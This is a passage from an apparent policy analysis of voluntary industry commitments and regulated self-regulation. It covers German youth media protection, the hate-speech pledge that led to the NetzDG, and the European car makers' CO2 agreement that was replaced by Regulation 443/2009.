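The institute judged the system favourably overall and saw no need to replace it. It found that companies and authorities had broadly accepted the system after initial difficulties, and that internet supervision had clearly improved. The various state youth authorities had previously dealt with only a few individual online cases, and the KJM had since given them a central body that everyone recognised.

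"Improved" here refers to the supervision. The evaluation did not measure how much harmful content children would have seen without the treaty. The shop visits and test orders came closest to testing compliance directly. They found no structural problems in large electronics stores, specialist shops or most German mail-order businesses, but these sellers fall under the federal statute for physical media rather than under the FSM or FSF.

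The findings showed that parents and children often knew the age labels but treated them as sensible advice for other people that they didn't need themselves. Children could also record late-night programmes or download pirated copies.

#### Who supervised the industry bodies?

Because the treaty restricts the KJM's power over member companies, somebody has to supervise the industry bodies. The institute found that the treaty did not set out this supervision adequately and that nobody carried it out systematically. The KJM could examine whether a body had exceeded its margin in one case, but this would not show whether the body's decisions as a whole matched the law, since a body could be slightly too lenient in every case without ever making an indefensible decision.

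*Entwicklungspfade für ein netzwerkgerechtes Jugendmedienschutzrecht* (Dreyer 2011), a later paper from the same institute, gives two reasons why supervision was difficult. The KJM had no right to demand information from the bodies, and its only sanction against a body was to withdraw recognition, which Dreyer considered a last resort. Withdrawal would have removed every member's protection, including that of members that had done nothing wrong, which made it too drastic to be a very credible sanction.

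#### Slow sanctions

Baranowski's (2008) English summary of the evaluation, *Analysis of the Youth Media Protection System*, reports that a sanction could take more than a year. The 2003 reform gave a single body, the KJM, the job of deciding whether a company had broken the rules, but left the responsible state media authority to hear the company and carry out the decision. More institutions worked on each case than before the reform, and the KJM's own administration was split between offices in Erfurt and Munich.

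The institute also worried that delays would weaken the incentive to join an industry body, because companies have a reason to join only if those outside must expect prompt punishment. The direct effect of a delay is small. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, a year's delay reduces the present cost of a fine by about 7 per cent. But a company that sees a rival publish the same content for a year without consequences may well conclude that the KJM will never punish anyone.

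#### The filter rule that nobody could use

The clearest failure concerned filter programs. The treaty allowed companies to put content unsuitable for children online if they made it detectable by a KJM-recognised filter program. Parents would install the program and choose an age. The institute liked the idea, which gave the whole industry an interest in good filters. But by October 2007 the KJM had not recognised any program, and the institute concluded that this part of the law had failed.

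By May 2011 there was still none. Dreyer gives several reasons:

- The treaty's description of how the programs should work was easy to misunderstand.
- Companies with content to distribute needed the filters, but filter makers had no obligation to produce them.
- The treaty contained no minimum requirements, so the KJM and jugendschutz.net wrote their own, and no program could meet them. The programs they tested blocked too many harmless pages.

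The damage was limited because companies could still use time slots or technical barriers. Dreyer notes that some online providers published certain content only at night, although sceptics had thought time limits unworkable on the internet. But families that relied on filters went without an approved one for years. The KJM recognised the first filter programs in February 2012, under the original treaty.

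### Did the KJM's guidelines help the industry bodies?

The treaty assigns the daily work to the industry bodies, but the institute thought the KJM was doing too much of it. Some of the KJM's guidelines were so detailed that they made it harder for the bodies to develop their own rules. The KJM had also issued press releases about cases before the responsible body had dealt with them. Companies have less reason to pay for an industry body if the regulator has already announced the answer.

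However, vague rules give a body room to be lenient towards the companies that finance it. Recognised bodies could also come to apply different standards, which would give companies a reason to choose the most lenient one. Common guidelines make this harder, and the institute itself credited the KJM with making decisions across Germany more uniform. In their official reasons for the latest amendment, the *Begründung zum Sechsten Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2025), the state governments also want the KJM to ensure uniform standards, with substantial involvement of the industry bodies. They present this as a way of strengthening regulated self-regulation.

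Both sides can cite the filter programs. The treaty had left the requirements open, so somebody had to write them. But the regulator wrote requirements that no product could meet. People in the industry might have noticed that problem earlier.

The current treaty divides power between the KJM and the industry bodies by subject. For age checks and technical barriers, the KJM must agree with the industry bodies on the requirements. For filter programs, it only has to consult them. On broadcasting times for films and series, a body's own guideline takes precedence if it stays within the margin of judgement, though lawyers were still disputing this precedence in 2011.

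It is hard to tell which side was right about the early years. The institute relied largely on documents and on people who worked in the system and had a stake in the answer. A better test would compare subjects on which the KJM had issued detailed guidelines with subjects on which it had not, to see where the industry bodies made more rules and better decisions.

### The amendment that collapsed in 2010

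After the evaluation, the governments made their own political assessment, and the states then drafted an amendment that focused on the filter problem. Companies would voluntarily label their content by age, and a correct label would satisfy their duty under the treaty. The states hoped this would produce enough labels to make filter programs reliable. As the evaluation had suggested, programs would have to match the current state of the art instead of a fixed standard.

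The institute welcomed these aims but thought the draft would weaken the industry bodies. The Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines novellierten Jugendmedienschutz-Staatsvertrags* pointed out that a company could ask a body to confirm its age label, but confirmation would not protect a non-member from the KJM. Filter makers had a similar reason to avoid the bodies. Approval from a media authority took effect at once, while a maker that applied to an industry body had to wait up to four months to see whether the KJM objected.

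Companies that labelled their content wrongly also risked a penalty, while those that ignored the voluntary labels did not. The institute thought this made no sense in a voluntary scheme, and the rule would indeed have punished companies that were at least trying to label their content. The current treaty exempts a company from the fine if it negligently chooses too low an age label.

The institute most sharply criticised the draft's treatment of two established bodies that rated films and computer games under the federal statute. The draft would have recognised them automatically for online content, without the KJM first checking whether they met its conditions. This would have widened the gap in supervision that the evaluation had found.

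In the public debate, many people who ran small websites didn't know whether they would have to label their pages, how to choose an age rating, or what would happen if they got it wrong. Some feared legal warning letters. Others asked how voluntary the labels would be if filters came to block every unlabelled page. Dreyer thought most of the uncertainty came from poor information, but he accepted that frightened amateurs might have published less, whatever the law really required.

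In December 2010 the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia rejected the amendment, which stopped it because a treaty between the states needs every state's approval. The latest amendment could also take effect only if every state had deposited its ratification by 30 November 2025, according to a paper from Bremen's state parliament (Bremische Bürgerschaft, 2025).

### The later amendments

The successor took effect on 1 October 2016 and dealt with two of the evaluation's main criticisms. It moved the assessment of filter programs from the KJM to the industry bodies, which must review each approval at least every three years. The KJM can declare an approval invalid within three months, but only if the body exceeded its margin of judgement.

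The amendment also gave the regulator milder tools than withdrawing recognition. Through the KJM, a media authority can now object to a body's decision and demand that the body annul it if the decision went beyond the margin. The authority can also require a body to carry out neglected duties. The bodies must send the KJM their decisions on filters and technical protection, with reasons. The treaty still doesn't give the KJM a general right to information about the bodies' other cases, so part of the old information gap remains.

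Another amendment took effect on 7 November 2020. According to the FSM, it added rules for video-sharing services such as YouTube, new labelling duties for online programmes, and requirements for advertising unhealthy food around children's programmes. The rules for video services implemented the 2018 European directive on audiovisual media and did not come from the German evaluation.

The latest amendment, in force since 1 December 2025, is the first to require makers of operating systems to provide a youth protection setting. Once a parent enters an age, the system allows only suitable apps and restricts browsers to search engines with a safe-search function. If nobody switches the setting on, the device works as before. Makers declare their own compliance, and the KJM publishes the declarations. Fines for violations can reach €2 million, four times the usual maximum.

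### Adjustment more than hardening

The companies' duties under the German system were enforceable from the start, so the evaluation had little to harden. It could only lead to better supervision or new duties.

| Fault found in 2007 | Change in the treaty | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The KJM could punish an industry body only by withdrawing recognition | It can object to single decisions and demand that a body do its duty | October 2016 | 9 years |
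| No filter program had recognition | The industry bodies assess the programs | October 2016 | 9 years |
| Nobody knew for certain who should judge age-verification systems | The industry bodies judge them, by requirements agreed with the KJM | December 2025 | 18 years |

The first change tightened supervision of the industry bodies. The second and third gave those bodies more responsibility, and the third mostly wrote existing practice into the treaty. None of the three placed heavier obligations on the media companies. Those came from the European directive and from the states' later decision to regulate operating systems.

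The review found the system basically sound, so modest adjustments were the right response in 2007. It is harder to defend the nine years and two attempts that legislators needed to change the filter rule, which had failed by the institute's own account.

The lawmakers of 2003 scheduled a review but set no trigger for changing the rules afterwards. The institute described possible remedies and left the choice to politicians, who had no deadline. The treaty could have said that the industry bodies would take over the assessment of filters if the KJM had recognised none by the end of 2007. Then the 2016 reform could have started in 2008, and no state parliament could have voted it down. By contrast, dissatisfaction with social networks' promises on hate speech led to a federal law, the NetzDG, within a few years.

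The need for unanimity probably explains much of the delay, and a national parliament might have acted faster. But a good evaluation did not by itself produce prompt action, even though nearly everyone in the system accepted the goal.

The states have planned another evaluation for around December 2028, three years after the latest amendment took effect. It is narrower than the first and will assess whether the new labelling and operating-system rules have achieved their aims. The states will write the report themselves, with help from the KJM, jugendschutz.net, a federal agency and other experts. The treaty again attaches no consequence to a bad result.

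The evaluators may also have little experience to draw on. The KJM had a year from December 2025 to determine which operating systems children commonly use, and the new duties begin one year after it announces its decision. If it took the full year, the duties would start around the end of 2027, and as late as the end of 2029 for systems already in production. The evaluators would then have about a year of experience with new systems and possibly none with many of the devices children own.

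European law may overtake the treaty before then. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU Kids Act with common rules for protecting minors on social networks, online games and other online services. In its key points on youth media protection (Bundesregierung 2026), the German federal government supports making platforms legally responsible at European level. It based these plans on the coalition agreement and the advice of an expert commission it had appointed.

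## The German hate-speech pledge: testing a promise and then replacing it

The German states took nine years to change a filter rule that had plainly failed, but the federal government moved from a voluntary promise on online hate speech to a law in 19 months. Facebook, Google and Twitter made the promise in December 2015, jugendschutz.net tested twice whether they were keeping it, and the justice minister set a deadline. In July 2017 parliament completed the Network Enforcement Act (Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, or NetzDG).

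### What the companies promised

Hate speech against refugees spread on German social media in 2015. In September the justice minister, Heiko Maas, agreed with Facebook to form the Task Force against illegal online hate speech, which Google (for YouTube), Twitter and several industry and civil-society groups joined. Its results paper, *Together against Hate Speech* (2015), lists practices that the companies would "aim to incorporate" by mid-2016. Under the most important one, most reported content was to be "reviewed in less than 24 hours and removed, if necessary".

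That wording didn't distinguish between reports from ordinary users and reports from specialist hotlines. A company could also review most reports within a day, wrongly reject them all and still claim to have kept the pledge. The ministry planned to evaluate the results around an event in summer 2016, but the paper specified no method for doing so and no consequence for failure.

The companies also had an existing legal duty to remove illegal content promptly once they learned of it, or risk liability for it. But no law required them to run a proper system for handling complaints, and the pledge was meant to fill that gap.

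### How jugendschutz.net tested the promise

Two federal ministries paid for the tests. The first full one, in July and August 2016, is the subject of jugendschutz.net's *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2016). Staff collected 622 posts that they judged illegal under two sections of the criminal code, one on incitement to hatred (including Holocaust denial) and one on the symbols of banned organisations. They then reported the posts in up to three rounds:

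1. They reported every post from an ordinary user account with no visible link to jugendschutz.net.
2. After a week, they reported whatever was still online through an accredited account. YouTube and Twitter offered this privileged channel to recognised organisations, but Facebook did not.
3. They finally sent the remaining posts by e-mail to a direct contact at the company.

In January and February 2017 they repeated the exercise with 540 posts, 180 for each platform. The results appeared under the same title, *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2017). In the table, "removed" includes posts that a platform blocked only for users in Germany.

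| Share of illegal posts removed | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an ordinary user's report, 2016 | 46% | 10% | 1% |
| After an ordinary user's report, 2017 | 39% | 90% | 1% |
| Within 24 hours of that report, 2017 | 33% | 82% | 0% |
| After all channels, 2016 | 91% | 98% | 82% |
| After all channels, 2017 | 93% | 100% | 100% |

jugendschutz.net concluded in 2016 that no platform was keeping the promise, and in 2017 that only YouTube was.

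At a committee hearing on the later bill, Bernhard Rohleder of the digital industry association Bitkom complained that lawmakers were relying on 200 cases in a country that produced at least 100 million posts a day (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 153. Sitzung*, 2017). That was roughly the number per platform, but even 180 posts are enough for a rough answer. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error on Facebook's 39 per cent would be about seven points either way. Facebook's decline since 2016 may therefore be chance, but chance can't explain YouTube's 90 per cent or Twitter's 1 per cent.

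A more serious weakness is that the sample wasn't random. Staff searched by hand for terms such as "Heil Hitler" and looked through the contacts of people who posted them. The results therefore describe fairly blatant posts, which should have been among the easier ones to judge.

No court had ruled on these posts either, so "illegal" was jugendschutz.net's own assessment. The companies eventually removed nearly all of them, which suggests that their specialists mostly agreed, though they may have preferred not to argue with the government's tester. Holger Herzog of jugendschutz.net told the hearing that the gap between the first and the final decision showed how much the companies' support teams still had to learn.

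### Which removal rate counts?

In the autumn of 2016, Maas said that the checks would continue until March and that he would legislate if "the removal rate remains so low" (Associated Press, *Germany*, 2016). He set a deadline but no target rate, and the removal rate depended on how posts were reported. The same news report put Facebook's rate at 46 per cent for posts flagged by users and 91 per cent once the testers had used their special channels.

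The verdict depended on which reports were counted. Across all reporting channels, the three companies removed 93, 100 and 100 per cent of the reported content in 2017, which left little reason to legislate. But two of them had failed badly on reports from ordinary users. The governing parties cited only the user figures in the bill for the NetzDG, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017), and concluded that the voluntary commitments had not been enough.

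The user figures were the better choice because the companies had promised to act within 24 hours, while the totals for all channels include posts removed up to three weeks after the first report, and only after an official body had asked two or three times. Most people who report a post also have no accredited account. The higher totals were still useful because they showed that the companies could recognise content that was illegal in Germany when the right staff looked at it. The fault therefore lay in how they handled ordinary complaints.

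A company lawyer could also have proposed a measure that respected the 24-hour limit. Of the posts that jugendschutz.net sent by e-mail in 2017, Facebook removed 76 per cent within a day and Twitter 80 per cent. (YouTube had only five posts left by then.) By that measure, Facebook and Twitter had both dealt with a clear majority in time.

Twitter's e-mail figure had been 3 per cent the summer before. Over the same months it added new options for reporting hate speech, yet it still removed none of the illegal posts within a day of a user's report. It had become far more responsive to the organisation that was testing it, but not to its users. jugendschutz.net could see this only because it had also tested undercover. If the ministry had announced beforehand that all channels would count, every company would have had a reason to prioritise reports from the recognised organisations.

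A government that announces the user rate instead gives companies a clear target, and they have little reason to complain afterwards that it chose the figure to suit the law it wanted. The ministry never did this explicitly. At the hearing, Martin Drechsler of the FSM, the online industry's self-regulation body, pointed out that the European Commission had been monitoring hate speech across Europe, had seen important progress and had decided against regulation for the time being.

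### What YouTube got for improving

YouTube went from 10 to 90 per cent in about half a year. jugendschutz.net had told the companies their results and suggested improvements. YouTube then added a form for reporting incitement under German law and opened its privileged channel to reports about comments. Published tests and a credible threat can apparently achieve a lot quickly, but Facebook and Twitter faced both, and neither improved its handling of user reports.

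The law covered YouTube anyway. Under the model of legislative threats, a company in this position has no reason to make a promise. The trigger applied to the industry as a whole, and YouTube could not make Twitter answer its users. The simple average of the three user rates rose from 19 to 43 per cent, entirely because of YouTube, but was still below half.

Twitter spent a year making less effort than YouTube to keep the pledge, and the same law then applied to both. A company that remembers this will want to know what its competitors are doing before it spends money on the next pledge.

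YouTube's loss was smaller than it looks, though. It had already built much of what the law would demand, and the law allowed fines only for systematic failures, so its risk of a fine was lower than Twitter's. The law also forced YouTube's rivals to bear similar costs. The bill's drafters estimated the extra cost at about €28 million a year for all the networks combined, although they admitted they didn't know what the companies were already spending.

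Lawmakers could have made the reward explicit, for instance by exempting any network that passed a repeat test from some of the reporting duties. They couldn't have named the two networks that lagged because, as Rohleder reminded the committee, German law forbids statutes aimed at particular companies. A general rule that any network could qualify for might have avoided that problem.

### What the law required

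The law took full effect on 1 January 2018. Heldt (2019) sets out its main duties in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*. They apply to commercial social networks with more than two million users in Germany. A network must offer a complaint procedure that users can easily find, remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, and normally decide on less obvious cases within seven days. A network that receives more than 100 complaints a year must also publish a report every six months. Fines can reach €50 million.

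The NetzDG covered 22 existing speech offences, including libel and defamation, and created no new ones. In its tests, jugendschutz.net had based its removal rates on only two. A swastika is easy to recognise, but whether a remark about a politician is a criminal insult may depend on the context and on how a court weighs free speech. The tests were therefore good evidence for a duty to remove Nazi symbols quickly, but rather weak evidence for extending that duty to the other offences.

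The bill's drafters had also cited false news as a reason for it, which they considered an urgent problem after the American election campaign of 2016. Christian Mihr of Reporters Without Borders told the committee that the drafters were mixing two different issues based on very little data. Nobody had tested how the companies dealt with false news.

The speed caused other problems. Rohleder noted that the government had notified Brussels of the bill before its own deadline for comments from associations had passed. Parliament corrected some of the draft. Echikson and Knodt (2018) report in *Germany's NetzDG* that Parliament dropped a duty to stop users from re-uploading illegal content and made clear that a single honest mistake would not lead to a fine. jugendschutz.net regretted the first change because a platform now had to wait for a new complaint each time the same post reappeared.

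### Reports that nobody could compare

The first reports covered January to June 2018. Heldt gives the numbers of complaints, and Echikson and Knodt the removal rates.

| January to June 2018 | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints under the NetzDG | 886 | 214,827 | 264,818 |
| Share of reported items removed | 21.2% | 27.1% | 10.8% |
| Share of those removals made within 24 hours | 76.4% | 93.0% | 93.8% |

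Facebook, the largest network, had by far the fewest complaints because it had made the form hard to find. YouTube and Twitter put a NetzDG option in the menu for reporting posts. Facebook's menu listed only violations of its own rules, and the NetzDG form sat behind a link next to its legal information. Users who found the form saw a warning that false statements could be punishable. Heldt doubts that this met the law's requirement of an easily recognisable procedure.

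All three companies also checked complaints against their own community rules first and turned to German law only if the post didn't break those rules. When Facebook removed a post under its own rules, it left that removal out of its NetzDG report. Echikson and Knodt point out that Facebook blocked 74 items in Germany for incitement to hatred in those six months, while it removed some six million worldwide as hate speech under its own rules.

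The larger problem is that the percentages have different denominators. jugendschutz.net counted how many of the posts it considered illegal were removed. The companies' reports give removals as a percentage of complaints, and an unknown share of those complaints concern lawful posts. Twitter's 10.8 per cent may therefore be far too low or about right, and we can't compare it with the 1 per cent from the tests. Parliament had made the promise binding, but the reports it required couldn't show whether the companies were now keeping it.

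Much later monitoring by jugendschutz.net, for the SafeNet project, gives a rough idea of how platforms handled ordinary reports. *Fact sheet No. 10*, which is undated but uses Twitter's new name, X, covers 906 reports of illegal hate speech to five platforms. The platforms checked 39 per cent within 24 hours and removed 28 per cent after the first report. They removed many others only after jugendschutz.net used its privileged channels or direct contacts.

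The platforms' performance also worsened during the project. The earlier *Fact sheet No. 4* found that they had checked 52 per cent of the first 284 reports within 24 hours, which implies that they checked only about a third of the later ones that quickly. The sample differs from the one used in 2017, and by then European law was replacing the NetzDG, so these figures can't show how well the German law worked. They do show that the gap between ordinary users and recognised organisations persisted despite that law.

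### Did the platforms remove too much?

Most critics of the bill feared instead that networks would delete lawful posts. A network risked a fine under the bill for leaving illegal posts online but faced no penalty under it for deleting lawful ones. Bernd Holznagel, a media lawyer, told the Bundestag committee that the bill rewarded companies for deleting posts and gave them no reason to examine complaints carefully or restore posts they had wrongly blocked. He expected the Constitutional Court to strike down the bill unless parliament improved it.

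An apparent example of overblocking came within days. In January 2018 Twitter suspended the account of *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that had mocked a far-right politician's post about Muslims. But Echikson and Knodt found no further press reports of doubtful removals over the following months and little evidence of widespread blocking. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns for the removal of extremist content, supported their study. Heldt, who is much more critical of the law, also thought the removal figures did not support the fear of overblocking.

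Both rely on the fact that the companies rejected most complaints. This rules out the worst prediction, that platforms would delete whatever anyone reported, but it is little evidence of whether they over-removed in milder ways. Suppose a platform receives complaints about 1,000 posts and removes 270. If 100 of the 1,000 were illegal, the platform has deleted at least 170 lawful posts. If 400 were illegal, all 270 removals may have been correct, and at least 130 illegal posts are still online. To find out, independent lawyers would have to examine random samples of the removed posts and of those left up.

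Some experts thought the law would do too little even if every company obeyed it. Ulf Buermeyer, a Berlin judge, argued that a social network post is old news after 24 hours and that its author can simply publish it again. He would rather have helped prosecutors identify the authors, since many were otherwise respectable people and a criminal case might well deter them.

### Self-regulation returns inside the law

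Several of the experts wanted to borrow from youth media protection. Wolfgang Schulz of the Hans-Bredow-Institut told the committee that regulated self-regulation had worked there and would keep the state at a distance from decisions about speech. He was uneasy that an agency under the justice ministry would supervise the networks. Rolf Schwartmann, another media lawyer, proposed that a company should not be fined for its procedures if it followed a recognised body's standards.

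Parliament added a version of this, allowing a network to pass a difficult case to a recognised industry body and leave the decision to it. Google and Facebook chose to work with the FSM, whose panels of three lawyers would give an opinion within seven days. Echikson and Knodt report that the partners expected five to ten high-profile cases a month. YouTube alone received about 36,000 complaints a month, so the panels could help settle borderline questions but had almost no effect on the daily handling of complaints, where Facebook and Twitter had failed the tests.

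### Few fines and a favourable evaluation

The Bundestag bill contained an estimate of about 500 fine proceedings a year over the handling of complaints. By November 2018 the Federal Office of Justice had not imposed a single fine. In 2019 it fined Facebook €2 million for failing to be transparent about the complaints it had received, rather than for leaving illegal posts online. The low number of fines may mean that the companies mostly obeyed. It may also reflect how hard the cases were to bring, since the office had to prove a systematic failure and, under the bill, obtain a court ruling that a post was illegal before it could base a fine on that post.

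The bill promised an evaluation within three years, and the government published it in September 2020. It attributed a clear share of the improvement in complaint handling to the law. The outside evaluators had sent questionnaires to the platforms, campaign groups, lawyers, prosecutors and the Federal Office of Justice. Like the 2007 evaluation of youth media protection, their evaluation couldn't show what people would have seen without the law. Some agitators also moved to services such as Telegram and the Russian network VK, where they had less to fear. If many of their readers followed them, part of the improvement on the large platforms was only hate speech moving elsewhere.

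Parliament amended the law in 2021, based on a bill the government had introduced before the evaluation appeared. The amendment required networks to make the complaint form easy to reach from the post itself and to review a removal if the post's author objected. These changes addressed Facebook's hidden link and part of Holznagel's criticism, more than three years after the law took full effect.

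### Replacement by European law

At the hearing, Drechsler had argued that the NetzDG broke an EU rule under which an online service answers mainly to the country where it is established, usually Ireland for the big platforms. The bill's drafters had relied on an exception for protecting public order. In November 2023 the European Court of Justice rejected general duties of this kind in a case about a similar Austrian law, which weakened the German law's legal basis.

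By then the European Union had its own statute. Maas had always described the German law as a first step towards a European solution, and the Commission cited the spread of national laws as one reason for its 2018 proposal on terrorist content. The much broader Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023 and to the rest in February 2024. Germany repealed most of the NetzDG in May 2024, after the 24-hour deadline that the companies had accepted voluntarily in 2015 had been binding there for about six years. The European act requires platforms to offer a complaint system, give reasons for removals and let users appeal, but it sets no general 24-hour deadline.

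## European industry agreements on cars, chargers and household devices

The German government replaced the hate-speech pledge with a law in 19 months. European car makers promised in July 1998 to cut the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars, and a law didn't replace that promise until April 2009. The car makers' promise was better on paper because it had a numerical target, a deadline, an intermediate check and yearly monitoring, and the European Commission had written that it intended to propose a law if the industry fell short.

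### The car makers' promise

In 1995 the average new car in the European Union emitted 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in the official test. A year later the Council set an objective of 120 grams by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. It wanted the industry to make most of the cut voluntarily, while fuel-economy labels and car taxes steered buyers towards cleaner models.

The European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) first offered to reach 167 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005. According to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Manual of European Environmental Policy* (2012), in 1997 the European Parliament called for mandatory limits, Austria pressed for them too, and the environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, warned ACEA that mandatory targets would not be in its interest. Early in 1998 ACEA improved its offer to 140 grams by 2008.

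Counted from 1995, the first offer meant a cut of about 1.9 grams a year and the second 3.5. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a more likely law brings a larger promise, and this is a fairly clear example. Some of the difference may have been ordinary haggling, since negotiators who expect pressure start low.

Eleven companies backed the final version of ACEA's commitment, whose full text is in the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998). They pledged to cut the average emissions of new cars they sold in the EU to 140 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2008. Some would start selling a model that emitted no more than 120 grams by 2000. ACEA gave an "estimated target range" of 165 to 170 grams for 2003, when it would also review whether the industry could get closer to 120 grams by 2012.

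Measurement was better than in most voluntary schemes. The Commission reported on progress every year, using figures from trade associations at first and registration data from the member states from 2002. The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, promised to reach the same 140 grams by 2009, so importers had less chance to undercut companies that were paying for cleaner engines.

In the preamble to its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission said it intended to propose legislation if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, measured in particular against the 2003 range. It left itself room not to do so if factors beyond ACEA's control had caused the failure.

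Denmark asked the Commission to draft the law at once, so that it would be ready if ACEA failed, but the other parties rejected this as a sign of bad faith. In December 1999 the Parliament asked for a legal framework for the agreement, according to the European Parliament's *Air pollution* (1999). The Commission refused because the car makers might think it didn't trust them.

So if ACEA failed, the Commission would have to decide who was to blame, then draft a law from scratch and get it past the governments of countries with large car industries.

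### No quotas for individual companies

The 140-gram target applied to ACEA's members as a group. No company had a target of its own, and each had agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute. If Fiat sold more small cars, Daimler could sell more large ones without raising the average.

The agreement also kept each company's results out of the Commission's official reports, to avoid distorting competition. This was a real concern, because rivals who divide up a joint target may also divide up the market. CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules* reports that the Commission examined the agreement under the competition rules and found no problem. But leaving out company results meant that a company that did nothing risked neither a penalty nor embarrassment in an official report. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, eventually published its own yearly reports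 on the major manufacturers' progress.

In Dawson and Segerson's example, one of two firms was willing to meet the target alone. In a group of eleven, a company that spent heavily on cleaner engines could easily have seen the others miss the target, and then faced the same law as they did.

### Why the 2003 check did not lead to a law

ACEA's members had already reached the range of 165 to 170 grams in 2000, and they bettered it in 2003 with an average of 163 grams. The European Commission reviewed the 2003 results in *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2005) and concluded that ACEA and JAMA had met all their obligations so far and were on track.

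The 2003 range was too easy to meet. ACEA's members started at 185 grams, so equal yearly cuts towards 140 would have brought them to about 157 by 2003. Meeting the range required cutting only 15 to 20 of the 45 grams in the first eight years, which left 25 to 30 for the last five.

ACEA had justified this by saying that cuts would start slowly and speed up later, because new technology would take time to reach the market and depended on cleaner fuels. That was plausible in 1998, but the cuts started fast and then slowed. ACEA members' average emissions fell by 13 grams between 1998 and 2001 and by only 2 grams over the next two years. A check on the level of emissions could not detect the slowdown, because the early cuts kept the average below the range.

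The Commission calculated that ACEA now needed to cut emissions by 2.8 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent if it had cut them evenly from the start. In 2003 ACEA had cut them by 1.2 per cent. It also declined to repeat an assurance about the 2008 target that it had given in earlier reports. A trigger based on the annual cut still required would have given the Commission good reason to start drafting a law.

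A missed range would have been hard to act on anyway. ACEA had written that the range "does not constitute a commitment of any sort", and the Commission had promised only to review the agreement thoroughly and consider a law. The reviewers weren't independent, because ACEA carried out the assessment jointly with the Commission, which had negotiated the deal. The German Aerospace Centre supported them. Their conclusions came out in June 2005, almost 18 months after the end of the year under review.

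### What the promise delivered

The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from cars in the EU* (2009) gives the yearly averages for the 15 countries that were EU members when ACEA made its promise.

| Period | Average at start and end (g/km) | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 to 1998, before the promise took effect | 186 to 180 | 2.0 g |
| 1998 to 2001 | 180 to 167 | 4.3 g |
| 2001 to 2007 | 167 to 158 | 1.5 g |

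By 2007, with one year to go, the industry had delivered 28 of the promised 46 grams. The pace of cuts more than doubled after the car makers signed, then dropped below its pre-signing level. The early cuts came from investments in better engines, which a company that never meant to comply would be unlikely to have made so soon. The pattern is therefore probably not the strategic delay that Glachant modelled, in which companies sign to gain time.

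Carmakers would have cut some of the 28 grams without any promise. Petrol prices rose by 74 per cent and diesel prices by 54 per cent between 1995 and 2005, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2007). These increases gave drivers a reason to want economical cars. But new cars also became 15 per cent heavier and 28 per cent more powerful between 1995 and 2004, which offset much of the gain in engine efficiency. Engines therefore improved considerably more than the CO2 figures suggest.

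Just Auto's *Auto industry rejects CO2 law idea* reports that ACEA blamed customers for wanting larger and safer cars and showing disappointing interest in extremely economical ones. But the companies had some influence over what customers wanted. Surveys in Britain and Germany found that the cars in advertisements emitted much more CO2 on average than the cars people bought.

Governments also did little of their share of the work. The labels had no visible effect on sales, and the member states never agreed on the car tax reform that the Commission proposed in 2005. This helps explain why the EU was so far from 120 grams, but it doesn't excuse ACEA for missing its own target of 140 grams, which it had said in 1998 it could reach without any new tax measures.

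Diesel cars, which generally emit less CO2 than comparable petrol cars, grew from 22 to 52 per cent of new registrations between 1995 and 2007. If their share had stayed at 22 per cent and each type had still emitted what it did in 2007, average emissions would have been only about 2 grams higher. The true effect was probably larger, since many buyers of big cars chose diesel. DieselNet's *EU*, an online summary, calls the agreements an important factor in the shift to diesel. The shift also worsened air quality, because diesel exhaust contains more of the fine particles that damage people's lungs.

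ACEA's members averaged 152 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, missing their target by 12 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers, who had a year longer, came within 3 grams of theirs, helped by a recession that led buyers to choose smaller cars. The Korean makers came closest to their target, although the Commission had been most worried about them in 2005.

### From the failed promise to Regulation 443/2009

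In October 2006 the environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, said he had lost faith in the voluntary approach. ACEA replied that the agreement ran until 2008, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. In February 2007 the European Commission wrote in *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and that it would turn to legislation.

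ACEA was right about the date, but the Commission didn't publish the 2008 results until January 2010. By acting on a forecast instead of waiting for the final figure, it saved about three years.

The European Commission then needed ten months to write a proposal. Its *Impact Assessment* (2007), which accompanied the proposal in December, lists a public consultation, a hearing and an outside study of possible rules. Officials had to decide who should be responsible for the cuts and how to divide them between makers of small and large cars. The 1998 agreement had set a collective target, which avoided both questions, so nobody had answered them in the nine years it had been running.

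The negotiations took another year. Manufacturers lobbied for a later start and smaller fines. France and Germany dominated the discussions among governments, while Britain and the Netherlands resisted weakening the text. The Parliament adopted a compromise in December 2008, and the law became final the following April.

The objective had become less demanding even before that. The Commission's February 2007 plan required car makers to reach 130 grams through better engines and left the last 10 grams to other measures, such as better tyres and biofuels. Jos Dings of Transport & Environment told Just Auto that the Commission had recognised "10 years late" that regulation was needed. He also complained that it was rewarding the industry's failure with a weaker target.

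#### A target for every manufacturer

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009), each manufacturer has its own target, which depends on the average weight of its cars:

*target* = 130 + 0.0457 × (*M* − 1,372)

*M* is the average weight of a company's cars in kilograms, and 1,372 was the average for the whole market. A company whose cars are 100 kilograms heavier than average is therefore allowed to emit about 4.6 grams more. This protected German makers of large cars and reduced the reward for building lighter cars.

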